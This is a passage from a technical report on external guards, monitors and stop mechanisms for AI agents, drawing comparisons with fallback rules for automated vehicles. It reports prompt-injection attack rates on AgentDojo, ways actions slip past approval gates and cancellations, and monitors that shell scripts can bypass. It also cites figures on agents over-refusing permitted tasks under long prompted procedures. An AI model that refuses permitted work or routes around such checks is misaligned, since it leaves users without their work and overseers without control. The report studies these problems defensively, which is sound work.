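2. Once the call is complete, the software reads the tool state that the rules mention.
3. It adds the call to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into a logical formula.
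4. An SMT solver determines whether the formula can be true. If so, the call goes to the tool.
5. If not, the software discards the call and samples another, with a penalty on repeating the same violation.
6. After a fixed number of failures, it gives the model an error message with the possible reasons.

Commercial providers don't reveal all the token probabilities, so for their models Agent-C waits for the whole call and, if the solver rejects it, sends the entire prompt again. This version gives the same guarantee as the one that controls individual tokens, but its retries use more tokens. Xiao and colleagues, who built ContrAgent, write that Agent-C relies on control over individual tokens, which is true only of the token-controlling version.

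Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve retail and airline customers under a written policy. They measured conformance to the policy and utility, which is the share of tasks that the agent completes without violating the policy:

| Guard | Average conformance, open-weight models | Utility of Qwen3-32B on retail tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 26% |
| DynaGuard (a language model as judge) | 74% | 10% |
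| AgentSpec (rules with triggers) | 82% | 37% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53% |

Stronger models gained less. Claude Sonnet 4.5's conformance rose from 77.4% to 100% and its utility from 71.8% to 75.2%. GPT-5's conformance rose from 83.7% to 100% and its utility from 66.1% to 70.6%.

The perfect conformance is weak evidence by itself, because a checker that stops every violation of its rules will score 100% whenever the rules capture the policy. The utility figures are more informative, since a guard could have prevented violations by making the agent useless, as DynaGuard nearly did. Some of the utility gain comes from the definition of utility, which counts a task as a failure if an unguarded agent completes it by breaking the policy. An agent that completed the same task properly would therefore score higher without being any more capable.

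Agent-C also checks whether a session may end. If a rule requires a ledger entry after each payment and the model stops without making that entry, Agent-C ends the session with an error status. Like any monitor that only controls calls, it can't make the entry happen.

### ContrAgent: contracts compiled to automata

ContrAgent checks each finished call before the tool runs and does not interfere with the model. Its rules are contracts with two parts. The assumption states what the agent's environment must provide, such as an approval service that returns valid answers, and the guarantee states what the agent must do in that case. If something goes wrong, the report shows which part failed. For example, an agent that pays without approval violates the guarantee, while a faulty approval service violates the assumption. Dogwood does not distinguish between assumptions and guarantees.

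When a call would break a contract, ContrAgent removes it from the trace and, depending on the contract, blocks the call, replaces it with a safe alternative or escalates to a person. It then tells the model which contract was involved and what to do next, for example to check the policy before issuing a refund. This feedback comes closer to meeting R4 than a bare denial would.

Xiao and colleagues tested this on SOPBench, where agents in seven kinds of customer service, from banks to libraries, have to follow a standard operating procedure. Each domain had 40 tasks, some of which the procedure forbids. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, the averages were:

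| Setup | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Typical extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% | None |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 seconds |
| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 seconds |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 seconds |

The contracts came from the same public procedures that define which tasks are forbidden, so a high score in the middle column was expected. The harm the alternatives did to permitted work is more useful to know. With the procedure in the prompt, the agent refused more as the procedures got longer, completing 87% of the permitted tasks with the fewest constraints but 18% of those with ten or more. ContrAgent completed at least 77% regardless of the number of constraints. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, blocked 45% of forbidden tasks with the procedure in its prompt and 98% with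 ContrAgent.

An agent does not always recover from a blocked call. In the healthcare domain, completion fell from 90% to 83% because the agent did not try again after receiving the block message, even though it was allowed to.

This test and Agent-C's both used models from 2025. Newer models may follow a long prompt better, which would narrow the gap between prompting and checks outside the model, but a prompt would still lack the guarantee that such a check provides.

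ContrAgent did less well against prompt injection. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides an attacker's instructions in tool results, it reduced successful attacks on GPT-4o from 47.7% to 11.1%, while the agent still completed 71.8% of its ordinary tasks. A filter that uses a language model to remove unneeded tools cut successful attacks to 6.8% with the same completion rate, but it took about 500 milliseconds per call, compared with 0.16 for ContrAgent. ContrAgent's figure may overstate its protection, because its contracts took the legitimate recipients from the benchmark's reference solutions. Across all the models in the test, 82% of the attacks it missed involved no malicious tool call. Many only distracted the agent or changed its written answer, which a guard on tool calls can't detect.

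The 0.79% reported for another version deserves little weight because its contracts came from recordings of the same attacks that Xiao and colleagues then used to score it. They call the result a diagnostic for that reason.

ContrAgent keeps some of the analysis that Dogwood lost. Before use, it checks whether all contracts can hold at once and, if they can't, finds the smallest groups that conflict. It can do this because it reduces each condition to a true-or-false proposition. For example, "at most five payments" and "more than seven payments" become two propositions, plus a rule that they can't both be true. The contracts can then be checked in a simple temporal logic where a program can always find the answer, whereas no program can do so for every formula of metric first-order temporal logic, the basis of Dogwood's core.

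The simpler logic makes R3 harder to write. If a contract stored the number of the approved invoice under a single name, an approval for invoice 18 would overwrite the one for invoice 17, and ContrAgent would refuse the payment for invoice 17, which R3 allows. The owners would need a separate name for each open invoice, or a custom test that searches a list of approvals.

### What an event depended on, and what a tool call leaves out

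Rules about order are often stricter than their purpose requires. For example, a rule that bans outside email after an agent opens the payroll file also blocks a harmless note to a supplier, because the policy engine checks only whether the file was opened first. A rule about dependencies would block the email only if something in it came from the file.

ContrAgent approximated this in its AgentDojo test by comparing values. It treated a recipient's address as untrusted if the address appeared in a tool's output but not in the user's message. This catches copied addresses but would miss salaries that an agent summarized in its own words, because no value would match. FORGE applies rules to systems of several agents. Its rules are written in Datalog, a logic language for deriving facts from other facts, so "the email depends on the file" can be derived from a chain of recorded steps through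 several agents. Xiao and colleagues note that FORGE's rules can require something to have happened before a call but can't require a follow-up.

*Tether* (2026) addresses two other gaps. It comes with machine-checked proofs, as VeriMon does, to guard against bugs in the policy engine. It also monitors agents at the operating-system level, tracking processes, files and network connections. An agent that can run shell commands could run a script that contacts the bank directly, and a log of tool calls would show only that the agent had run a script.

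### Rules for the current call, with added state

AgentSpec and Progent, two of the better-known guards, mainly check the current call. An AgentSpec rule has a trigger, such as an attempted payment, conditions to check in the current situation, and an action to take if they hold. Progent restricts which tools an agent may use and with which arguments. Both work well for a limit of $2,500 per payment. In the comparison by Kamath and colleagues, AgentSpec more than doubled the conformance of open-weight models.

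Such systems can still enforce R1 and R3 if their owners write the code that keeps the record. A test can enforce R1 by looking up a stored total, as a Cedar policy can when its context includes the total. For R3, the set of rules can serve as the record. When staff approve invoice 1041, a program could add a rule that permits its payment, then delete the rule when the agent pays or an hour has passed. In both cases, the owners have to make their code handle parallel payments and restarts, which Dogwood's users can leave largely to AgentCore.

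For the accounts-payable agent, R1 still belongs in the payment ledger if possible, while Dogwood is a good fit for R3, provided that approvals have numbers. Other agents call for other choices:

| Approach | Choose it if | What speaks for it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar with a stored total | Only one or two rules need history | Automated analysis still covers the other rules | The application has to keep the total correct |
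| AgentSpec or Progent with added state | Most rules concern single calls | Simple rules, with room for custom tests | The owners write and test all the record-keeping |
| Dogwood in AgentCore | Calls already pass through an AgentCore gateway | Order, counts and sums in one policy, with the log included | One session, 24 hours and 25 temporal policies |
| MonPoly or EnfGuard | Rules cover weeks, or missed deadlines need action | Long windows, and EnfGuard can act before a deadline | The owners have to connect it to the agent's tools |
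| Agent-C | The agent should find a permitted alternative by itself | Higher task completion in tests, even with strong models | Retries cost tokens, and time limits need extra code |
| ContrAgent | The same rules should block calls and grade old logs | Very fast checks, and a search for conflicting rules | Rules that match many open items are awkward |
| Tether | The agent can run shell commands | Monitoring below the level of tool calls | The agent has to run inside its sandbox |

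## How automated vehicles handle leaving their operating domain

Denying calls stops new payments under R4 but doesn't hand the work over to a person. Makers of automated vehicles have had to work out such handovers in detail, because a car at highway speed keeps moving if its software takes no action.

### Who takes over at the limit

An automated driving system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions its makers designed it for. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) uses the European Union's definition, which includes the weather, the location, the time of day, and features of the road and traffic. One ODD might be "divided highways in daylight, up to 130 km/h, without snow".

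Most of the other terms come from J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE International. The dynamic driving task is operating the vehicle from moment to moment, which includes steering, braking and reacting to traffic but not choosing the destination. A fallback is the response when the system can no longer perform that task. Under J3016, the two triggers for a fallback are a failure that affects driving and an exit from the ODD, according to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026).

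A fallback may end in a minimal risk condition. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) explains that in J3016's 2021 edition, this is basically where a vehicle stops, and what it does while stopped, "when a given trip cannot or should not be continued". An older definition, in the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), gives the purpose as reducing the risk of a crash. Kröger and Brettin stress that the condition is only the least risky state available and may not be safe. For example, a car stopped on a narrow shoulder could be in the best place it could reach and still be in danger.

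In J3016, automation Levels 3 and 4 differ in who performs the fallback. A Level 3 system drives within its ODD, but a "fallback-ready user" must respond to its requests to take over. That person becomes the driver during the fallback (Hogan Lovells, *The road to autonomous vehicles*, 2021). In an example from SAE International (2016), a Level 3 system for freeway traffic jams reaches a crash scene and alerts the person to take over. The person drives around the crash, so the car does not need to reach a minimal risk condition.

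At Level 4, the system performs the fallback itself. SAE's example is a driverless car that develops a fault in a city center. It turns on its hazard lights, pulls onto the shoulder, parks and calls for assistance.

The 2021 edition allows some automated fallback at Level 3 (Butcher, 2021, *SAE refines AD and ADAS level definitions*), so the boundary between Levels 3 and 4 is less sharp than these examples suggest. The current edition, SAE International's *SAE J3016 (SEP2026)* (2026), summarizes Level 4 as automated driving in which nobody has to drive "to mitigate risk". It defines terms but is not a safety standard, so the required warning times and braking limits must come from elsewhere.

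### Describing the domain

An ODD description lists attributes, such as the type of road or the amount of rain, with permitted values for each. The permitted values can depend on one another, according to a proposal for UN guidance summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). For example, a system might be able to drive at 130 km/h on a dry road but only at 80 km/h in rain.

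ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023, sorts the attributes of an operating domain into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements such as other traffic. OpenODD is a project of the industry standards body ASAM on a machine-readable format for describing these domains. Both deal mainly with where the domain's boundary lies. The system's design and regulations determine how the vehicle responds to crossing it.

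An ODD can limit a rate, such as rainfall in millimeters per hour, but checking that limit requires only the current reading, unlike checking R2. A rule such as "at most ten minutes in heavy rain" would require a record of how long the car has been driving in it.

### An exit under UN Regulation No. 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer a car within its lane and control its speed up to 130 km/h. They may operate only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. A driver must stay in the seat, ready to take over, so these systems correspond to Level 3. The regulation has applied since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations.

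The system can start only if the driver deliberately activates it and seven conditions hold. The road, the weather and other surroundings must be suitable, the driver must be belted in and available, and the system must have passed its self-check and have a working data recorder. If any condition stops holding, the system must normally issue an immediate request for the driver to take over, which the regulation calls a transition demand.

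Some exits are foreseeable. The regulation calls a situation that the system knows about in advance, such as the end of the highway section, a planned event. The system then has to ask early enough for the car to stop before that point even if the driver never responds. The minimum distance depends on two numbers in the regulation. The system waits at least 10 seconds for the driver, and then aims to brake at no more than 4.0 m/s². At a speed of v meters per second, the distance in meters from the request to standstill is therefore

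10v + v² / (2 × 4.0)

This comes to about 413 meters at 108 km/h (30 m/s) and about 524 meters at 130 km/h. The car needs more room if it brakes more gently, and less if it slows down while it waits.

Here is the sequence at 108 km/h if the driver does nothing:

| Time | What happens | Distance so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The system asks the driver to take over with a visual signal and a sound or vibration, and shuts off films and other entertainment on the car's displays | 0 m |
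| 4 s at the latest | The warning becomes more urgent and includes a vibration or other physical signal | 120 m |
| 10 s at the earliest | The minimal risk maneuver begins, with hazard lights | 300 m |
| 17.5 s | The car stands still and the system switches itself off | 413 m |

Unplanned events include roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings and approaching emergency vehicles. The system has to send the driver a takeover request as soon as it detects one, but this may be too late for the car to stop before reaching it. Suppose the system detects a fog bank 200 meters ahead. At 108 km/h, the car reaches the fog in less than seven seconds, while the system is still waiting for the driver. The system is allowed to slow the car down in the meantime, but generally not to stop it.

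The system therefore has to keep driving for a while outside its ODD. J3016 allows for this too. According to the teleoperation paper, an automated system may briefly operate outside its ODD after a rapid change such as bad weather or obscured lane lines. The paper also considers a remote driver who deliberately takes a car beyond its ODD and then loses the connection. The car still needs an automatic way to stop, but leaving the ODD can't be the trigger because the car has already left it. In both cases, the fallback has to work outside the ODD.

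After a severe failure of the car or the system, the system may start the minimal risk maneuver without waiting 10 seconds, and may brake harder. If a collision is imminent, the system immediately makes an emergency maneuver, braking fully if necessary. It carries on driving once the danger has passed, so an emergency maneuver doesn't by itself count as leaving the domain.

Under the regulation, a driver takes over by steering, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. Taking hold of the wheel alone counts only if the system also confirms that the driver is attentive, for example because they are looking at the road ahead. If the driver does none of these, the takeover request stays active until the minimal risk maneuver starts.

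Detecting that nobody can respond takes longer. The system may treat a driver as available if it has detected at least two signs of this, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds. After that it may warn the driver for up to 15 seconds before it makes a transition demand, and then it waits at least 10 seconds. If a driver lost consciousness at 108 km/h, a system that used all of this time would drive on for 55 seconds, or 1.65 kilometers, before it began to stop. Shorter waits would reduce this distance, but they would also stop more cars on highways when their drivers were about to take over.

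The maneuver should end in the safest place available, such as a hard shoulder. Systems that drive faster than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes to get there, while slower ones may stop in their own lane. During a lane change, the car uses its turn signal instead of its hazard lights so other drivers can tell where it is going.

After the stop, the hazard lights stay on until someone turns them off, and the car isn't allowed to move without manual input. The driver can't activate the system again until the engine has been restarted. This keeps the car from alternating between driving and stopping when the weather hovers around the limit. A restart doesn't prove that the original problem is gone, so the activation conditions have to check for it.

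### Leaving the stopped state without a driver

A driverless car needs another way to determine when it may continue. Under the EU rule that Kröger and Brettin cite, a fully automated vehicle may leave the minimal risk condition only after its self-checks, a human operator or both have confirmed that the cause is gone. ISO 23793-1 (2024) is stricter and always requires a person to interact with the system before it resumes.

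Kröger and Brettin collected nearly 30 reasons for a minimal risk maneuver, including software errors, flash ice and misbehaving passengers. What happens next depends on the reason. A car stopped by local fog can continue when the fog lifts, whereas one with a broken sensor may need a tow truck. They found that the regulations don't specify what to do if the cause persists, or how to handle partial failures such as the loss of a backup power supply.

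A remote operator then has to decide whether the car should stay put, rejoin traffic or move to a better place. The operator may be looking after several vehicles, and may suddenly have to understand an unfamiliar situation from incomplete data after a long period with little to do. Kröger and Brettin consider errors rather likely, though they expect fewer as operators gain experience. They base this on an analysis of the tasks, not on measured error rates.

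Stopping isn't always the best response. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* argues for a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions to suit different faults. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) distinguishes faults that let a car continue with reduced abilities from faults after which it only has to reach a stop. Kröger and Brettin describe research on restricted ODDs, which let a car with limited abilities keep driving under narrower conditions, and on smaller domains for rare situations, such as driving more slowly when it is freezing.

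### The UN regulation for all automated driving systems

In June 2026 a UN forum approved broader rules, which UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. The rules are a global technical regulation, which countries write into their own law, and UN Regulation No. 185, under which countries recognize one another's approvals.

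No. 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. On July 30, the United Nations (2026) notified the parties that No. 185 will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, so it could take effect at the end of January 2027.

The rules divide automated driving features into those that rely on a fallback user (ADSF-1) and those that do not (ADSF-2), according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an explainer from AUTOCRYPT, a company that sells vehicle security. An ADSF-1 system must verify that the user is ready before it transfers control. If the user doesn't respond, it must bring the vehicle to a "mitigated risk condition", the new rules' counterpart to the minimal risk condition.

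No. 185 leaves manufacturers more freedom than No. 157. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), it relies more on manufacturers' safety management, written safety case and monitoring of vehicles in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. The rules set out when a vehicle needs a mitigated risk condition, but not how to reach it or what the end state should be. Under proposed guidance summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the vehicle should come to a full stop with the parking brake on. Possible examples include stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking spot.

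This flexibility makes sense for rules that cover both buses and small delivery vehicles on many kinds of road. But it makes an approval depend heavily on whether the manufacturer has thought of the right situations and, if it hasn't, whether the authority notices.

Working papers listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) show that several details of the handover were still open in the fall of 2026. The text doesn't make clear whether a notice telling the user to get ready to drive starts the handover. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed that it should not. They also proposed that if the user still isn't suitably engaged when the time runs out, the system should abandon the handover and perform a fallback. A British paper raised questions about whether a feature should switch off after reaching a mitigated risk condition, and what the vehicle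 should record after leaving its operating domain.

### Cruise: a pull-over that caused harm

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked but still hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was underneath. California's Department of Motor Vehicles found that it traveled about 20 feet and reached 7 mph before its final stop. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24.

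Cruise said in a recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal safety regulator, that its software had misclassified the crash as a side collision, so the car pulled out of traffic instead of staying where it was. The recall covered 950 vehicles, and the updated software would have kept the car stationary.

The car detected that something had happened and that it should not continue its trip, but it chose the wrong place to stop. Pulling over is often safer than blocking a lane, but only if nobody is under or right next to the car, and the software had misinterpreted the collision. Staying where it first stopped would have been safer, but the car moved again without confirming that it was safe to do so. A human operator might have made the same mistake from the same data, so requiring human approval would have helped only if the operator could see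 the pedestrian.

The case also shows why records must cover the whole maneuver, not just its end. NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in 2024 because its initial crash reports omitted that the car dragged the pedestrian. No. 185 has a related gap in its list of reportable events. In a paper summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE pointed out that the item on failed fallbacks doesn't cover a vehicle that reaches a mitigated risk condition in an unsafe place or gets into a conflict on the way. A collision with an injury is presumably reportable under another heading, but a near miss during a pull-over might not be.

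### Waymo: cars in a construction closure

In 2026 several driverless Waymo cars entered a freeway construction closure, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo, which says there were no injuries or collisions, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept its cars running on city streets.

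The difficulty here arose before any choice of a safe state, because a fallback starts only if the system recognizes that it has reached a limit. A car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one will not begin its stopping maneuver, however good that maneuver is. The car that tried to pass the patrol cars must have detected something in its way, but it apparently treated them as an obstacle rather than an instruction to stop. Stopping behind them would have been simple and safe. The choice was harder for the cars already inside the closure, because a stationary car could block workers or emergency vehicles.

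No. 157 lists road construction and enforcement vehicles among the unplanned events that are very likely to happen. Its rules don't apply to Waymo in California, but they show that designers should expect such a closure as an ordinary exit from the operating domain. Unlike the end of a highway section, a closure may be missing from the map, so the car has to recognize it from cones, signs and other people's behavior.

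Crash statistics can easily leave out this kind of failure, because a car that enters a closure without hitting anyone adds nothing to the number of injury crashes. Fortune also reported Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. A fleet can have a crash record that good and still fail to detect when it has left its domain.

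## Exit conditions for agents, compared with vehicles

An agent can miss a limit just as a car can, so its exit rule should start from something a program outside the model can measure. The rest of the rule covers the warning before the exit, the actions the agent may still take while it winds down, the state it must end in, the person to notify and the condition for resuming. R4, as the owners first wrote it, leaves most of this open. A full version might look like this:

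| Part | Budget nearly spent | Approval service silent |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The 24-hour total reaches $4,500, or a new invoice would take it past $4,500 | No reply for two minutes |
| Warning | Message to the clerk on duty at $4,000 | Message after one minute |
| Permitted wind-down | No new invoice; up to $500 to finish invoices already started; ledger entries, receipts and status checks with the bank | The same, but only payments that already have a valid approval |
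| End state | No payment in progress, queued job or active sub-agent, and a list showing each invoice as paid, unpaid or unknown | The same |
| Person notified | The clerk, then a supervisor after 30 minutes without an answer | The same, plus whoever runs the approval service |
| Resuming | A person restarts the agent once the total is $2,000 or less | A person restarts it once the service has answered test requests for ten minutes |

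If both triggers apply, the agent has to meet both conditions for resuming.

### Keeping money for the wind-down

The last $500 is for work the agent has already begun. For example, if it has paid the first of two $400 installments on an invoice when the exit begins, it may still pay the second, as long as R2 and R3 allow it.

R4 also triggers when a new invoice would take the total past $4,500, because a trigger based only on past spending would not protect this money. With $4,000 already spent, the agent could pay a $1,000 invoice without breaking R1 and bring the total to $5,000. The drawback is that a large invoice can end the agent's day early, as a $2,200 invoice would with $2,500 already spent. The owners could instead pass such an invoice to a person and let the agent continue with smaller ones.

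Nor is $500 always enough. If three invoices each have a $400 installment outstanding, closing them costs $1,200. Before the agent starts an invoice, the ledger has to check two sums:

settled + reserved + new payment ≤ $4,500

outstanding installments on all started invoices, including the new one ≤ $500

Together they keep the cost of finishing everything within R1's $5,000.

An agent that has used up its budget for model calls can't write a handover note, so besides setting aside money, the owners should either reserve some tokens for the note or have ordinary code write it from the ledger.

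### A gap between stopping and restarting

R1's window moves, so the total falls as old payments drop out. Suppose the agent exits when small bills bring the total to $4,500, and can resume whenever the total is below that. When a $50 payment from the day before drops out, the agent restarts, pays a $50 bill and exits again, so the clerk gets a handover for every bill.

With a restart threshold of $2,000, the gap is $2,500, which equals the largest payment the agent may make, so any single permitted invoice fits after a restart. Requiring a person to restart the agent also helps, much as UN Regulation No. 157 requires an engine restart. But a clerk who clicks "restart" at every message would bring the problem back, so R4 needs both the gap and the manual restart.

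Because of the gap, the current total alone does not determine whether R4 allows the agent to work. At a total of $3,000, the agent may work if it has not yet exited, but must stay stopped if it has. The system therefore has to store whether the agent is working, winding down or stopped, and keep that record through software restarts and new sessions.

### How far the comparison with vehicles goes

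ISO 34503, as summarized in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, requires a vehicle at the border of its operating domain to start either a minimal risk maneuver or a transition to a fallback-ready user. R4 combines the two by having the agent wind down while a person is on the way.

| Stage | Automated vehicle | Accounts-payable agent | Does it carry over? |
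|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the limit | Sensors and maps | The ledger and a timer | Yes, and a total is easier to measure than fog |
| Warning | Early enough to stop before a known limit | At $4,000 | Yes |
| Takeover | A driver in the seat, within seconds | A clerk, within minutes or hours | Only partly, as the agent must be able to wait |
| Fallback without a response | The car brakes and stops | A program closes started work | Yes, if it works without the part that failed |
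| End state | Standing still, in the least risky place available | No unfinished work, and a list for the clerk | The idea does, but its content depends on the task |
| Resuming | The cause is gone, and some systems need a manual restart | The total is low enough, and a person restarts the agent | Yes |

The fallback is the easiest stage to get wrong. A wind-down that needs new approvals will stall if the approval service has failed, and a model stuck in a loop can't carry out the wind-down.

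An agent has a clear advantage over a car because it can often do nothing safely, even if it has to wait all night for a clerk. But what it leaves behind can still cause harm. If it has paid an invoice without writing the ledger entry, a colleague may pay the invoice again. A lock on a supplier's record keeps others from correcting it, a queued job may send a payment at midnight, and a sub-agent may continue as if nothing had changed. *Physical AI* (2026) describes the same problem in robots. A robot arm holding a heavy load may have to put it down before stopping.

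*ARC-2* (2026) points out that the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop procedure that lets them "come to a halt in a safe state". The paper proposes a gradual version, in which the system loses its full permissions, slows down, continues its current action until it reaches a safe intermediate state and then asks a person to take over. The request must describe the system's state, the trigger and what the person needs to do.

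However, no standard defines the safe state for each task, and that state may not be a full stop. In *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a customer-support assistant may continue with limited answers where a safety-critical controller would halt. The owners of the accounts-payable agent have to define the safe state themselves, and the main part of that definition is the list of invoices in R4's end state.

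### Stop commands that do not stop everything

R4 assumes that the agent's software stops when told to. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested this on six widely used agent frameworks. A user who pauses, rejects or cancels something would expect four guarantees:

1. While a run waits for approval, none of its actions that are subject to approval take effect.
2. A rejected action never takes effect.
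3. When a run resumes, no action takes effect a second time.
4. Once the user sees that a run has been canceled or has timed out, nothing further takes effect.

The frameworks' documentation implies these guarantees but does not formally promise them. Khan tested them with small programs that use no language model, so the results depend only on the frameworks:

| Framework | Action lands during an approval pause | Action repeats after resuming | Action lands after cancellation | Action lands after a timeout |
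|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | Has no approval before an action | Not tested | Yes | Yes, and the caller waits for it |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The results in the first column occur because a framework may run several tool calls from one step in parallel, and an approval pause suspends only the branch that asked for approval. For example, an agent might ask for approval of invoice 1041 and, in the same step, email the supplier that the money is on its way. The email goes out while the clerk is still reading the request, so a rejection comes too late to stop it. In 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, all 577 actions scheduled alongside a pause took effect during it, while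 none of the 694 scheduled for later did.

Whether a cancelled tool stops depends on details that users rarely see. In several Python frameworks, a tool stopped properly if it ran as asynchronous code, but the same tool finished its action if it ran on a separate thread. For R4, a payment could therefore go out after the controlling program had recorded the agent as stopped.

Khan then connected four language models to LangGraph and gave them three tasks that tend to produce the dangerous combination of calls. In 215 of 1,200 runs, an action took effect during the approval pause. GPT-4o caused 133 of these, Llama 3.3 70B 56, Claude Sonnet 4.6 26, and DeepSeek's model none. The action took effect whenever a model issued the calls together, so the differences between models reflect only how often each one did so.

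Ordinary work seldom triggers the problem. Khan examined 431 steps with tool calls from two models on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Of the 71 batches with a consequential call, none included a harmless lookup, because the models tended to gather information in parallel and then act one step at a time. But GPT-4o put two consequential calls together in 9 of its 52 batches. When Khan gave it tasks with two independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying the team, it issued both calls at once in all 500 runs. Paying a supplier and sending a payment notice is a task of this kind. Newer models may combine calls more or less often, but the frameworks should keep handling a given combination the same way until their developers change them.

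Khan also collected 13 public reports of related failures. They show that users run into repeated actions and failed cancellations. None describes an action that took effect while an approval was pending, but such a case might easily go unnoticed.

### A gate outside the framework

Khan's remedy, SoundGate, is a separate program that must check every action before it takes effect. Each request includes the run, a key for the action and whether the action needs approval. SoundGate refuses the request if someone has canceled the run or rejected the action, or if it has already released an action with that key. Otherwise it holds actions that need approval and releases the rest. With SoundGate in place, no action got through during the pause in any of the 1,200 runs, and the check added about a millisecond to each write.

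This holds only if every action passes through the gate, and a developer may forget to connect a tool. Khan also tested operating-system rules that block a tool's network connections to anything but the gate. An unconnected tool then fails with an error instead of silently bypassing the gate. Actions that don't use the network, such as writing to a shared folder, need further restrictions.

The gate can't take back an action it has released, and it doesn't ensure that anyone answers an approval request. A timer can reject requests that wait too long, which is useful when people may take hours to reply. In Khan's test, the rejection stood even when a valid approval arrived later.

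Once the owners cancel a run, the gate refuses everything from it, which in R4's case includes the missing ledger entry. The owners should therefore create a separate run for the wind-down, with permission only for closing work, before they cancel the original one.

### Withdrawing permission from delegated and queued work

Suppose sub-agent X puts a payment in a queue at 15:00. At 15:01 the owners cancel the accounts-payable agent, confirm that its process has exited, and revoke its access token. At 15:05 the program that empties the queue sends the payment using its own credentials.

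Every observation at 15:01 was correct, but none of them covered the queue. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, define a stronger goal, which they call root-scoped quiescence. The root is the original grant of authority, here the owners' permission to pay suppliers. The goal is reached when no new action can rely on the withdrawn grant and the system has accounted for the actions still open at the withdrawal or accepted shortly after it. Their protocol has four main steps:

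1. A central ledger retires the current version of the grant, much as a new authority epoch does. From then on, nobody can create or extend a permission under it.
2. Every service that can carry out an action installs a fence and refuses later requests that rely on the retired version.
3. Each service reports the tasks, credentials and messages it still holds. Messages between services have unique numbers, so the system can match each one sent with what became of it.
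4. A verifier returns "quiescent", "not quiescent" or "indeterminate". A timeout never counts as success.

The message numbers reveal messages in transit, which separate reports would miss. While a payment request is traveling between the two servers, the agent's server can truthfully report that it has nothing left to send, and the bank's server can truthfully report that it has received nothing.

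The first two steps happen at different times. If the ledger retires the grant at 15:01 and the payment tool installs its fence at 15:03, the tool may still accept a payment at 15:02. That payment stands, but the tool must issue a receipt for it, so the payment appears on the clerk's list.

Stopping an agent should not stop everything connected to it. For example, a sub-agent that reads documents might also work for the company's tax agent under a separate grant. The sub-agent may continue its work if that grant alone is sufficient and the system explicitly switches the work to it. If the work needs both grants, it has to stop.

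Zhu and Wang tested an implementation in 17 cases on a local system. With cancellation alone, an action that the agent had already scheduled still took effect in both trials. It also took effect when they retired the grant without a fence. When they retired the grant and used a fence, the service refused the action, even after a restart and when another process held outdated data. The tests did not involve an outside provider. If a bank could neither list pending payments nor refuse old ones, the verdict would remain "indeterminate", and R4's list would have to show those payments as unknown.

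### Approvals that outlive their reason

Unused approvals can also remain valid after the agent exits. Suppose staff approve invoice 1060 at 14:50 and the approval service fails at 15:00, before the agent has paid. The clerk pays the invoice by hand at 15:10 and restarts the agent at 15:30. The approval is 40 minutes old and unused, so R3 permits a second payment. To prevent this, the handover should cancel every unused approval on the clerk's list.

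Coding agents can have a similar problem on a longer timescale. *When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined eight of them and found that several reuse approvals in later tasks or sessions. This spares users repeated questions, but it may permit an action whose effect has changed since the user approved it.

One remedy is to tie a permission to the part of the task that needs it. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents Portico, which can let a coding agent edit an extra file and withdraw that permission once the tests pass. Portico and a version that never withdrew permissions completed the same tasks. Afterwards, Portico refused all ten attempts to reuse an old permission, while the other version allowed all ten. Portico is designed to refuse such attempts, so the more useful result is that withdrawing permissions did not reduce task success.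 The wind-down permission in R4 could likewise end once the ledger shows no open invoices.

Withdrawing a permission doesn't stop a call that the system has already allowed but that hasn't taken effect yet. Portico's guarantee covers these calls only if the system handles them one at a time or checks them again just before they take effect.

### Checking at the moment of effect

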